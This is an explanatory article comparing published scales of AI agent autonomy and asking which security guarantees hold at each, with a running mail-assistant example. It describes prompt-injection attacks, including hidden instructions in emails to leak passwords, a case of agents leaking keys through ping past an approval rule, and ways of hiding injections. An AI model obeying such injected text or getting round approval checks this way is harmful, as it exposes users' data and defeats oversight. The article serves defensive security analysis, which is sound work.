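# Levels of AI agent autonomy and the security guarantees that hold at each

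## What is an autonomy level, and what is a security guarantee?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling software tools to carry out a task. Some agents only look things up and advise, while others change code, place orders or send mail for hours with nobody watching. Developers, standards bodies and researchers have published scales that rank agents by some measure of independence. An autonomy level is a step on such a scale.

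A security guarantee is a stated property that holds against a stated attacker, under stated assumptions, because something outside the model enforces it. This is stricter than a rating that treats low autonomy levels as safe and high ones as dangerous. Whether any autonomy level comes with such a guarantee depends on how the agent is built and which of its parts can enforce anything.

### How an agent works

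The software developer Willison (2025) settled on this definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

A mail assistant might have four tools, which let it read its user's inbox, search the user's private files, fetch web pages and send mail. The user asks it to find the printing firm's March invoice and forward it to the accountant. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the developer's instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request into one long text, called the context. The model continues this text with a request to call a tool, such as an inbox search for "March invoice". The model cannot open the mailbox itself,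 so the harness runs the search and adds the result to the end of the context. The model then uses the longer context to request a file search for the accountant's address, and later a call to the send tool. The loop stops when the model writes an answer that contains no tool request.

Because the harness carries out every action, a rule in the harness binds the agent whatever text the model produces. A drawback of the loop is that, by the second step, the same context contains both the user's request and text written by the printing firm.

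Earlier steps in the context serve as the agent's short-term memory. Willison says long-term memory is best built as extra tools that let the agent save notes and read them later. Those notes remain after the task ends. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, treats persistent memory as a separate security boundary because text that an attacker plants there can steer tasks long after the original message is gone.

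The AI company Anthropic adds the environment to the list of parts, meaning where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* points out that a well-trained model can still be attacked through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

### Capability, autonomy and permissions

People often call an agent "powerful" without distinguishing between its capability, autonomy and permissions. Capability is how well the agent performs the tasks it attempts. Autonomy is how far its developers designed it to operate without a person's involvement. Permissions are what the surrounding software lets it read, change or send, regardless of what the model outputs.

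In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Their example of high autonomy is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised. An attacker who fully controlled it would gain little beyond wrong sums and wasted computing time, though wrong sums could still do harm if somebody relied on them. Their example of low autonomy is a highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action. If it had the mail assistant's four tools, one careless "yes" could send a confidential file to a stranger. Feng and colleagues call what the calculator agent lacks "agency". "Permissions" is a narrower term, but an engineer can read permissions off a configuration.

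NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, which draws on the company's own work on securing agents, similarly attributes most of the risk to the tools. Without a tool that can do something sensitive, the main danger from a manipulated model is misinformation, however complicated the workflow. More autonomy makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict and untrusted data harder to trace, so the risk is harder to analyse even where the possible damage stays the same.

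Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports scores that the company's model Claude gave to 998,481 tool calls from customers' software. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and, separately, for risk, meaning the harm that could follow if something went wrong. Calls that monitored email and alerted people to urgent messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records for users averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are a model's estimates for single calls taken out of their sequence, and they measure potential harm rather than resistance to attack, but they are some evidence that higher autonomy does not always come with higher risk in ordinary deployments.

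The same research suggests that an agent's autonomy depends on more than its capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic reasons that each new model should have produced a jump if capability alone were driving it.

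Permissions also differ from authorization, which is what the responsible person has assigned the agent to do. The user above authorized one message to one accountant, but the send tool lets the agent send any message to anyone.

### What there is to protect

Security engineers usually classify harms by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means nobody changes data, or the actions taken on it, without authority. Availability means the system works when its users need it.

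For the mail assistant, confidentiality fails if the contents of the inbox or private files reach someone the user did not choose. Anthropic gives the standard example of an email containing instructions for the agent to forward the last ten messages to an attacker's address.

Integrity fails if the assistant sends mail the user never wanted, but it can also fail when the assistant only reads and summarizes. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a case that the security company Barracuda described, in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI summarizing the inbox to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. An employee who trusts the summary then wires the money.

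Availability gets less attention. Baek and colleagues list attacks that push an agent into endless rounds of reasoning, replanning and tool calls until it has used up its time or budget. A message that did this to the mail assistant would leave its user with no assistant and possibly a large bill. Their survey also treats the integrity of an agent's goal, memory and actions separately. This distinction is useful when a corrupted note in memory causes a wrong action a week later.

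A single change to the assistant can protect one property without protecting another. Removing the send tool eliminates one way for secrets to leak, but it doesn't keep the false payment details out of the summary.

### Prompt injection

Most of these attacks depend on prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets the model to follow instructions that conflict with those of the developer or the user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the developer's. NVIDIA observes that the damage then usually stays inside that person's own session. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read later, and may never interact with the agent directly. Text that an outsider could have written is untrusted content, which makes up most of an inbox. An email can contain hidden instructions and still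 look ordinary to a human reader. According to Mascellino, Barracuda most often saw them hidden in HTML comments, text styled to be invisible, Base64-encoded data and zero-width characters.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to stop by comparing it with an older attack, SQL injection. Many websites build database queries in a language called SQL, and early ones pasted the visitor's input into the query. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a form could make the database run it. Parameterized queries fixed the problem by setting the structure of the query first and passing the input separately, so the database can never interpret that input as a command.

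The fix works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The model only processes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can make attacks harder by marking untrusted text or training the model to give it less weight, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in that text. Filters for known phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

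Current models convert every token, whether instruction or data, into a point in the same mathematical space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that such a model cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something in its architecture enforces a separation between instructions and data. The theorem does not rule out models in which injections very rarely succeed, or a future architecture with the separation built in.

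Even that separation would leave a gap, because false data, such as an invoice with the wrong account number, can do damage without containing any instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, acknowledges this limit.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they should assume the confusion will happen and limit the consequences with safeguards that are not themselves language models.

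### The four parts of a guarantee

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out what such a safeguard needs. Someone with authority writes a policy, which states the property to protect. The designer specifies what the attacker can do, and which components have to work correctly for the argument to hold. A reference monitor, a component outside the model, then checks every requested action against the policy before the action runs. The model counts as untrusted throughout. Suppose the mail assistant's developer removes the send tool. The resulting guarantee might read:

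- Property: no mail leaves the user's account through the assistant.
- Attacker: anyone who can place text in the inbox, the files or a web page, even text that takes full control of the model's output.
- Assumptions: the harness runs only the tools on its list, none of the remaining three can send mail by a side route, and the attacker has not broken into the machine underneath.
- Enforcing mechanism: the harness, which has no send function to call and no credential that the mail server would accept for sending.

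Nothing here depends on how the model responds to a clever email. If the model asks to send mail, the request fails.

Suppose the developer keeps the send tool and reports that the model refused in 99 of 100 tests. The measured attack rate, the share of test attacks that succeed, is then 1%. This is useful evidence about risk, but only the model's own behaviour stops an attacker from sending mail, and attackers can try again. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Adding a second language model to monitor the first would not turn this evidence into a guarantee, because hostile text can fool the second model too. Anthropic trains its model to recognize injections, monitors live traffic and hires outside testers to attack its systems, and states that even together these safeguards "are not a guarantee".

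Guarantees fail as well, usually through their assumptions. Claude Code at one time required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for ping, which checks whether a remote machine responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack in which instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and then ping an address containing them. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker's server. The approval rule worked as written, but its developers had missed this way of sending data out.

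The wording of the property matters. "No mail leaves" is much weaker than "no private data leaves", because an assistant that can't send mail but can still fetch web pages can put private data into the address of a page. Enforcement also can't show that a policy was the right one, since a harness applies a badly chosen rule as reliably as a good one.

### What a clean test record supports

A developer may do better than 99 out of 100 and report no successful attacks at all. How much that supports depends on the number of tests, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose every test attack has the same unknown probability *p* of success, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

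(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true success rate were any higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials. Therefore, 3/*n* is an upper bound on the success rate at 95% confidence.

For 300 independent tests the bound is 1%. A system that stops all 300 attacks could therefore still let through one attack in a hundred, or ten of the thousand hostile messages an inbox might receive. Lowering the bound to one in ten thousand takes 30,000 tests with no successful attack, and no finite number of tests lowers it to zero.

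Independence is hard to achieve. Testers often write a modest number of scenarios and run each one several times, because a model's output varies from run to run. Suppose the 300 tests were 30 scenarios run ten times each. If each scenario either always works or never does, nine of every ten runs add no information, so the tester has only 30 observations and the bound is about 10%. If the repeats were as informative as new scenarios, the bound would still be 1%. The bound for a real test set is somewhere between the two, and it can't be worked out from the total number of runs alone.

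The bound also covers only attacks like the ones in the test, because *p* is an average over the attacks the testers tried. An attacker can search for one wording that works and then send it to everybody.

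## What do the proposed scales of autonomy measure?

The proposed scales of autonomy measure different things. Some rank agents by what the user does while the agent works. Others rank them by how far the model controls the order of the program's steps, which actions the agent may take, how much accountability an organisation accepts for it, or the model's cognitive ability. Two agents rated "level 3" on different scales can therefore have almost nothing in common. A security guarantee names a property, an attacker, some assumptions and an enforcing mechanism. Published levels seldom supply all four, partly because they were written for other purposes, such as designing interfaces or deciding who inside a company must approve an agent.

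Many of the scales copy the levels of driving automation. The Society of Automotive Engineers' standard J3016 runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5, full automation. At level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, credits the standard with giving regulators, manufacturers, insurers and drivers a common vocabulary, and proposes six levels for agents on the same pattern. The idea of grading automation is older than J3016. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

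Every car can steer, brake and accelerate, so a driving level only has to describe how the person and the machine divide the work. An agent's possible actions, however, depend on which tools its developer connected. A scale that describes only the division of work leaves those tools out. Combining both in a single number assumes that the agent's share of the work and the range of actions its tools allow increase together.

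### The user's role

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, separates scales that describe how much of a task the system can perform from scales that describe the role of the AI or the user. The user-role scale of Feng and colleagues has become a common starting point. *TrustX* uses it, and several other frameworks adapt it.

The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision. Its hypothetical example takes one request at five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and computer each time. The user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

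- Level 1, the user as operator. The user plans the work and the agent helps on demand, for example by suggesting search terms or summarizing a report that the user has opened. It takes no action unless the user invokes it or approves its suggestion.
- Level 2, the user as collaborator. Both of them plan and both of them work, often in parallel. The user might edit the agent's draft plan, hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.
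- Level 3, the user as consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise, such as which literature deserves a closer look. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
- Level 4, the user as approver. The agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve alone, such as a failure, a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. It displays its plan without waiting for comments. The user may specify beforehand which actions require approval.
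- Level 5, the user as observer. The agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of intervening.

As of June 2025, "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. The paper names each level after the user's role, and at level 2 the user is a "collaborator". These names can cause confusion because an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues applies some of them to the AI, which is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3.

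The agent in the example has the same tools at every level, so its level doesn't show what it can access. At both level 1 and level 5, it can run code and shares the user's file system. The levels differ in how often a person has a chance to notice a bad action and how much of the plan that person has understood by then.

Each level also comes with controls that Feng and colleagues consider essential, such as approval of consequential actions at level 4. These could support a guarantee, but the definition doesn't specify what enforces them. Feng and colleagues list how an agent can reliably determine when to seek approval as an unsolved question. If the mail assistant's model decides which actions are consequential, a hostile email might cause it to treat forwarding the inbox as routine. If the harness instead holds every call to the send tool until the user answers, the email can't remove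 that step, but the assistant is at level 4 in both cases.

They also caution against reading too much into the difference between neighbouring levels. Some companies' safety frameworks set risk thresholds by whether an agent can complete a task autonomously, such as generating its own revenue. A level 5 agent that earns money unaided would cross that threshold, while a level 4 agent that stops to ask would not, and so would look safer. They argue that if a user can restart the level 4 agent with one simple approval, the two agents pose similar risks. This argument is most convincing when the person giving approval wants the outcome, because the extra step is then little obstacle. The step offers more protection against an outsider trying to trick the agent, but only if the user can tell that something is wrong with the request.

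The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's narrower scale, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, has four levels: the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. The scale leaves out who planned the task, so it is easier to apply to a single tool call than to several hours of work.

### Actions and oversight on one axis

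AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, sorts agents into four "scopes" and recommends security controls for each. AWS uses "agency" for the range of actions a system may take, which is close to its permissions, and "autonomy" for how freely it decides and acts without human intervention. A scheduling assistant illustrates the scopes:

- Scope 1, no agency. The user asks for a meeting time, and the assistant reads the calendars and suggests one. The user makes the booking.
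- Scope 2, prescribed agency. The assistant suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user approves.
- Scope 3, supervised agency. The user asks for a meeting, and the assistant picks the best slot and books it without checking back.
- Scope 4, full agency. The assistant reads an automatic summary of a meeting, sees that six people agreed to meet again on Friday, and books the session although nobody asked it to.

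AWS acknowledges that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. But its comparison of the scopes rates the two the same in each scope: none, limited, high and full. In practice, the matrix is therefore a single scale, with no place for an agent whose agency and autonomy differ.

That is the main objection in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A read-only agent that monitors a system continuously has no scope of its own, because agents in Scope 1 run only when a person starts them. Huang also objects to the name "no agency", because a read-only agent still chooses what to search for and how to combine the results, and those choices alone can expose confidential data.

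Huang's alternative is a grid of nine cells that classifies agents by access (read-only, write-only or read/write) and by three degrees of independence from human oversight. Huang calls the degree of independence "agency level", although it corresponds to what AWS calls autonomy. For example, a fraud-detection agent that analyses millions of payments a day without being asked has the highest degree of independence, but its access is read-only because it can flag suspicious payments but not block them.

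The grid fixes the problem with the single axis, but Huang then reintroduces a single number, a risk score that multiplies one to three points for access by one to three points for independence. The fraud agent scores three, while a write-only agent that needs approval for every change scores two. Yet elsewhere in the same article, Huang calls the fraud agent "inherently lower risk" than that write-only agent. The verdicts conflict because they compare different harms. An attacker who controls the fraud agent may be able to leak customers' transactions but can't alter them, and roughly the reverse is true of the write-only agent. Ranking the two agents requires deciding how much a breach of confidentiality matters compared with a breach of integrity.

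In another post on its security blog, AWS states that effective security depends on deterministic controls outside the agent. The matrix helps customers decide how rigorous those controls should be, according to AWS, which doesn't present a scope as a protection.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates the axes more finely. It keeps the five user roles for autonomy and adds five levels of agency. At agency level 1, the model works only on text that someone supplies. Level 2 adds safe local tools, such as code running in a sandbox, and level 3 adds read access to outside sources. Level 4 covers changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and level 5 covers changes that are hard to undo, such as payments.

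On the agency scale, reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who authorized it. For example, a person's approval doesn't make a payment easier to reverse. For the mail assistant, saving a draft is agency level 4 and sending it is level 5, so a developer could lower the assistant's agency by replacing the send tool with one that only saves drafts. This change might hardly affect the user's role.

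Safin and Balta's two axes also allow combinations that the AWS matrix lacks. One is an "autonomous monitor" that runs by itself with read-only access, for example to scan new legislation and post briefings to an internal dashboard. They consider it viable even under strict compliance rules because it can't alter any system of record. This argument concerns integrity and leaves open what the monitor might disclose. Posting to a dashboard also requires some write access, so text from outside could still reach everyone who reads the briefings.

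Reavis keeps a single axis but makes it more specific, ranking agents by how people authorize their actions. At level 0 the system only provides information. A person approves each action at level 1, and a whole plan or batch of actions at level 2. At level 3 the agent acts freely inside boundaries set in advance and refers anything beyond them to a person. Those boundaries might allow expenses up to $1,000, or changes to test systems but not to live ones. At level 4 people monitor the agent for anomalies and step in when they see one. A level 5 agent can set its own goals, and Reavis considers it unsuitable for enterprise use today.

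This proposal comes closer to a guarantee than most because it calls for an enforcing mechanism. Reavis argues that a policy restricting an agent to development systems is meaningless if the agent has access to production and nothing technical stops it from acting there. Still, the level alone is a poor measure of risk, because risk depends mostly on an agent's boundaries, and two level 3 agents can have very different ones. Reavis offers the scale for discussion and leaves open whether a system should have one level or a different one for each kind of action. The mail assistant supports the second option, since its developer may well let it read mail without asking but require approval before it sends any.

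### Accountability and capability

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives each system two ratings. The Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 to C5, describes what the system can technically do. The Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, reflects how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume for it. The distinction comes from workplaces, where a person may be able to do a job but still need a manager's approval before starting.

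An A1 agent carries out a small task when a person calls it, and an A2 agent gives advice that people may act on. An A3 agent carries out multi-step work under supervision. An A4 agent pursues a goal within fixed constraints without anyone approving the individual steps, and an A5 agent makes operational decisions within policies that the organisation has authorized. Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which limits the level it can receive. A C4 system, for example, can receive at most A4. They then move down one level at a time until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

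ExxonMobil has applied this framework to two deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Reviewers rated it C4 but allowed only A3, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data that depends on it. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, where it only advises, because a wrong decision about equipment size can't be reversed once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues say the deployments demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report only the reasoning behind each rating and don't compare failures or attacks before and after the framework was applied.

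The word "permission" in their title means what the organisation allows, so an Allowed Autonomy Level states what an agent is authorized to do. It doesn't automatically restrict what the software lets the agent do. If the oil-field adviser held credentials that could change equipment settings, it would still be an A2 system on paper, but an attacker who took control of it could change those settings. The deployed data system has technical controls, including a cap on the number of loops and checks that carry the user's identity through to each tool, but the definitions of the levels don't require them.

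A3 is also broad. At this level, an agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible or come with some means of limiting the damage. An assistant that asks before sending each message qualifies, and so does one that files mail into folders without asking, as long as the user can move the messages back. An attacker has to get past a person only in the first case.

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks agents by cognitive ability on five levels. Level 1 agents follow scripts and keep no internal state. Level 2 agents have limited memory and can do some planning for specific tasks. Level 3 agents use outside tools and plan, act and revise their plans in a loop. Level 4 agents also reflect on their own failures and change strategy. Level 5 agents are fully autonomous, with persistent goals and human values.

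The survey is most useful for security where it maps abilities to the new risks they create. Persistent memory exposes an agent to planted notes. Tools let an agent turn a mistaken belief into a harmful or irreversible action. Self-reflection can reinforce an error when the agent treats its own earlier conclusions as facts.

The scheme works less well as a ranking because developers can add these abilities in any order. A developer can connect a payment tool to an agent with no long-term memory, or give years of saved notes to one that only writes drafts. The survey also treats the risks of tool use as starting at level 3 but places Siri and Alexa at level 2, even though they manage calendars, which involves calling a tool. Because the definition of level 5 includes human values, the scheme has no level for an agent with the same freedom but worse values.

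Su and colleagues argue that future agents should not depend solely on static access controls and that safety should emerge from the agents' own reasoning about risk. Better reasoning might well lower the measured attack rate, but it doesn't guarantee security. Their proposed architecture also includes runtime checks on tool calls, which could enforce limits on those calls if the checks run outside the model.

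*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this scale for a different reason, that it concentrates on the inside of a single agent. The paper instead uses three tiers: agents that think, agents that act through tools, and groups of agents that work together. A false belief remains an error of information in the first tier, becomes a wrong operation in the second, and can spread from agent to agent in the third. These tiers give a better indication of how far damage can spread, but they still don't specify which tools or data an agent has.

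### One mail assistant on seven scales

In one configuration, the mail assistant starts only when its user gives it a task. The model can read the inbox, search the private files and fetch web pages in any order, but the harness holds each outgoing message until the user approves it.

Feng and colleagues would put this assistant at level 4 of 5, since it plans its own work and consults the user only for approval. On Reavis's scale, which runs to 5, it is at level 1, where one example is an AI that shows each email draft before sending it. The assistant is in Scope 2 of 4 on AWS's scale and at A3 on Zheng and colleagues' scale. Safin and Balta would give it autonomy level 4 and agency level 5. On Su and colleagues' scale, it is closest to level 3, because it plans and calls tools in a loop. On NVIDIA's scale, which ranks the model's control over program flow, it is at the top level, 3.

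The same software thus ranks near the bottom of Reavis's scale and at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, and both rankings are correct. Reavis measures how closely a person authorizes the actions, and here that person sees every message. Feng and colleagues measure how much the user contributes to the whole task, and a user who only answers yes or no contributes little.

The differences between the scales matter more when the configuration changes. If the developer removes the approval step, the assistant moves to Scope 3 on the AWS scale and to level 3 or 4 on Reavis's, depending on whether any boundaries remain. It moves to A4 on Zheng and colleagues' scale, unless something like a delay before sending counts as mitigation. On the user-role scale, it moves to level 5 if the user can no longer intervene, but stays at level 4 if it still stops to ask for missing passwords. Its NVIDIA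 and cognitive levels don't change, even though an attacker no longer has to get a message past the user.

If the developer keeps the approval step but removes the send tool, the assistant loses its most dangerous permission. Its level on the user-role scale may still rise, because the user has nothing left to approve and only reads the result. The assistant also fits poorly in the AWS matrix. Its read-only access suggests Scope 1, but Scope 1 also requires fixed steps, and this assistant chooses its own steps.

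In a third change, the developer restores the original configuration and connects the assistant to the whole company's files instead of one person's. An attacker who gets a single message past the user can now steal far more, yet none of the seven levels changes. A careful reviewer at ExxonMobil would presumably notice the difference and might refuse to allow A3, but the definition of A3 doesn't depend on how sensitive the data are.

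Some authors have concluded that a single number cannot adequately describe an agent's autonomy. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model for multi-agent systems, lists five dimensions of autonomy: task duration, the range of possible actions, the openness of the environment, delegated authority and the ability to create more agents. It attributes risk to combinations of these dimensions and avoids a single level in its general analysis, although it uses five labelled steps to describe its scenarios.

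### Properties that follow from the definitions

A level can still imply a security property. For example, a level may include only agents that can't change anything. The table below lists the properties that hold if software outside the model enforces the level's definition, even when an attacker controls everything the model writes. The scales don't specify an attacker. Levels missing from the last column have no such property.

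Most of these properties restrict what an agent may do or change. Very few restrict what it may read or disclose, so its autonomy level is usually poor evidence of how well it protects confidential information.

| Scale | Variable ranked | Property that follows from the definition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, levels 1–5 | The user's role | Level 1: the agent takes no action until the user invokes it or approves. Level 4: actions classed as consequential need approval. Level 5: the user can shut the agent down. |
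| AWS, Scopes 1–4 | Permitted actions and human oversight, combined | Scope 1: the agent changes nothing. Scope 2: it changes nothing without approval. |
| Huang, nine cells | Read and write access; independence from oversight | Read-only row: the agent changes no data. Write-only row: it reads nothing beyond predefined inputs. |
| Safin and Balta, two scales of 1–5 | The user's role; scope and reversibility of actions | Agency level 1: the agent reaches nothing beyond the text supplied. Levels 2 and 3: it changes no external records. Level 4: it makes only external changes that are cheap to undo. |
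| Reavis, levels 0–5 | How people authorize actions | Level 0: the agent takes no actions. Levels 1 and 2: it acts only on an approved action or plan. Level 3: it acts only inside set boundaries. |
| Zheng and colleagues, A1–A5 | Accountability the organisation accepts | A2: the agent only advises. A3: every action is approved, reversible or mitigated. A4 and A5: actions stay inside constraints or policies set beforehand. |
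| NVIDIA, levels 0–3 | The model's control over program flow | Levels 0 and 1: no text can change which steps run or their order. |
| Su and colleagues, levels 1–5 | Cognitive ability | Level 1: nothing an attacker writes persists in the agent's internal state. |

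## What can be guaranteed once the model chooses its own steps?

A designer who knows every step an agent can take can check in advance whether an outsider's text can reach a sensitive tool. This check gets harder as the model gains more control over what happens next, and NVIDIA's scale ranks systems by that control. Once the model chooses freely in a loop, nobody can inspect every possible run. Guarantees are still possible, but they must come from rules that the harness applies at every step, and those rules also block some legitimate work.

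### From a fixed chain to a loop

At level 0 of NVIDIA's scale, one request produces one call to one model, and ordinary security for a web service is enough. At level 1, one request sets off several calls in a fixed order, whatever the user's input or the models' outputs. A level 1 mail assistant might fetch the day's messages, summarize them and display the summary. The designer can trace the data through the chain of calls by hand. If text from the inbox would reach a sensitive tool, the designer can often prevent this by running that tool first.

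At level 2, the model makes choices at fixed decision points. It might classify a message as an invoice, a meeting request or neither, and each answer selects a branch the designer wrote. No branch leads back to an earlier step, so the designer can list every possible run and examine the ones that contain untrusted text. At level 3, the model decides whether, when and how to call tools, and when to hand control back to the user. It can also revise its own plan. For example, a level 3 mail assistant might decide to search the inbox, then the files, and then send a message.

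A fixed chain has one possible path, and three two-way branches in a row give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A model that chooses freely among five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, not counting variations in the arguments of each call or runs that are shorter or longer than ten steps.

Up to level 2, a designer can prove a statement such as "no text from the inbox reaches the send tool" by checking every path. The check is feasible at these levels, but a system can still fail it. For example, a fixed chain that pastes incoming mail into outgoing mail will fail.

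NVIDIA argues that most of the risk lies in the tools. A fixed chain that includes a payment tool can therefore be fairly safe if untrusted text never reaches that tool. A level 3 agent can also be fairly safe if it has no sensitive tools and its output is validated before anyone uses it. An agent that combines a loop with sensitive tools takes more work to secure.

A proof is still possible with 9.8 million paths. If a property holds when a run starts, and every step the harness allows preserves it, the property holds after any number of steps. The guarantee for an assistant without a send tool works this way. The hard part is finding a rule for single steps that stops an attack but leaves the assistant useful.

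### Taint, and why it spreads

For level 3, NVIDIA recommends taint tracing. The software marks a run as tainted once untrusted data enters it. After that, the software either refuses to run sensitive tools or asks a person to reauthorize each use.

In a fixed chain, the taint mark only travels forward, and the designer can see where it goes. In a loop, the harness adds each result to the context, and the model reads the whole context before choosing its next step. After the assistant has read one stranger's mail, any later call may reflect what the stranger wrote, including a second call to a tool whose first call was unmarked. NVIDIA describes taint tracing at level 3 as "almost intractable" in the general case. Marking everything after the first untrusted read is easy, but it leaves almost nothing unmarked, because nobody can tell from outside which parts of the context the model used.

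The bluntest response is a fence, which permanently removes the dangerous tools at the first untrusted read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) presents machine-checked proofs about when this works. The proofs compare the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an injection never lets an attacker tell apart two values of the user's data that couldn't be told apart through any input to the reference agent. With the fence, the agent is secure for every plan and whatever instructions the model obeys, as long as each injection triggers a single call and when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or the monitor's answers.

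To prevent leaks of private data, an assistant has to lose its send tool before it first reads untrusted content. If it reads a hostile email, then a private file, and only then gives up the tool, the model can send the file before the tool is removed. Giving up the tool between the email and the file is better, but the model can still send any private data that was in memory from the start, such as notes from an earlier session.

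Dongol's theorem covers agents for which a trusted planner fixes the plan before any untrusted text arrives. It doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan from which to build the reference agent. A level 3 assistant can still have a cruder guarantee, that it sends no mail after it first reads untrusted text, because the harness can enforce this without knowing any plan. But this rule also prevents the assistant from forwarding an invoice it finds in the inbox.

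### Labels that travel with the data

Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can do anything the agent can do for its user. Information-flow control tries to separate legitimate actions from those caused by mistakes or injections by recording where data came from and who may see it. The harness labels each piece of data, works out labels for anything derived from it, and checks the labels before running a tool.

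Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how this works for agents. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it. When the agent derives something from several inputs, the result gets the strictest combination of their labels, which is called the join and written ⊔:

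- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- public ⊔ secret = secret
- {Ana, Ben} ⊔ {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}, where the sets list permitted readers

The model's output gets the join of the labels on everything in its context. This is usually stricter than necessary, but it is safe because the output can't depend on anything the model didn't read.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two policies based on these labels. The "trusted action" policy allows a call only if the model chose it in a context free of untrusted data. The designer can require the same of particular arguments, such as a message's recipient. The "permitted flow" policy allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient may already read that data.

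Tools with lasting consequences must satisfy the trusted action policy. Tools that send data out must satisfy either that policy or the one that limits who can receive the data. If a trusted context leads to the release of private data, the system assumes the user wanted the release. If the context is untrusted, an attacker may have chosen the call, but the data can reach only people entitled to it.

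### One hostile mail

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to find the printing firm's March invoice and forward it to the accountant. A stranger has also sent a mail titled "March invoice", which contains a forged invoice and hidden instructions for the assistant to search the user's files for passwords and mail them to the stranger. The harness lets only the sender and the recipient of a mail read it, so only the user can read both invoice mails.

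| Call that the model requests | Label of the context | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox for "March invoice" | Trusted, public | Runs it. Both mails come back as untrusted. |
| Search the files for passwords | Untrusted, user only | Runs it, because a search changes nothing and sends nothing out. |
| Send the passwords to the stranger | Untrusted, user only | Blocks it. The context is untrusted and the stranger isn't a permitted reader. |
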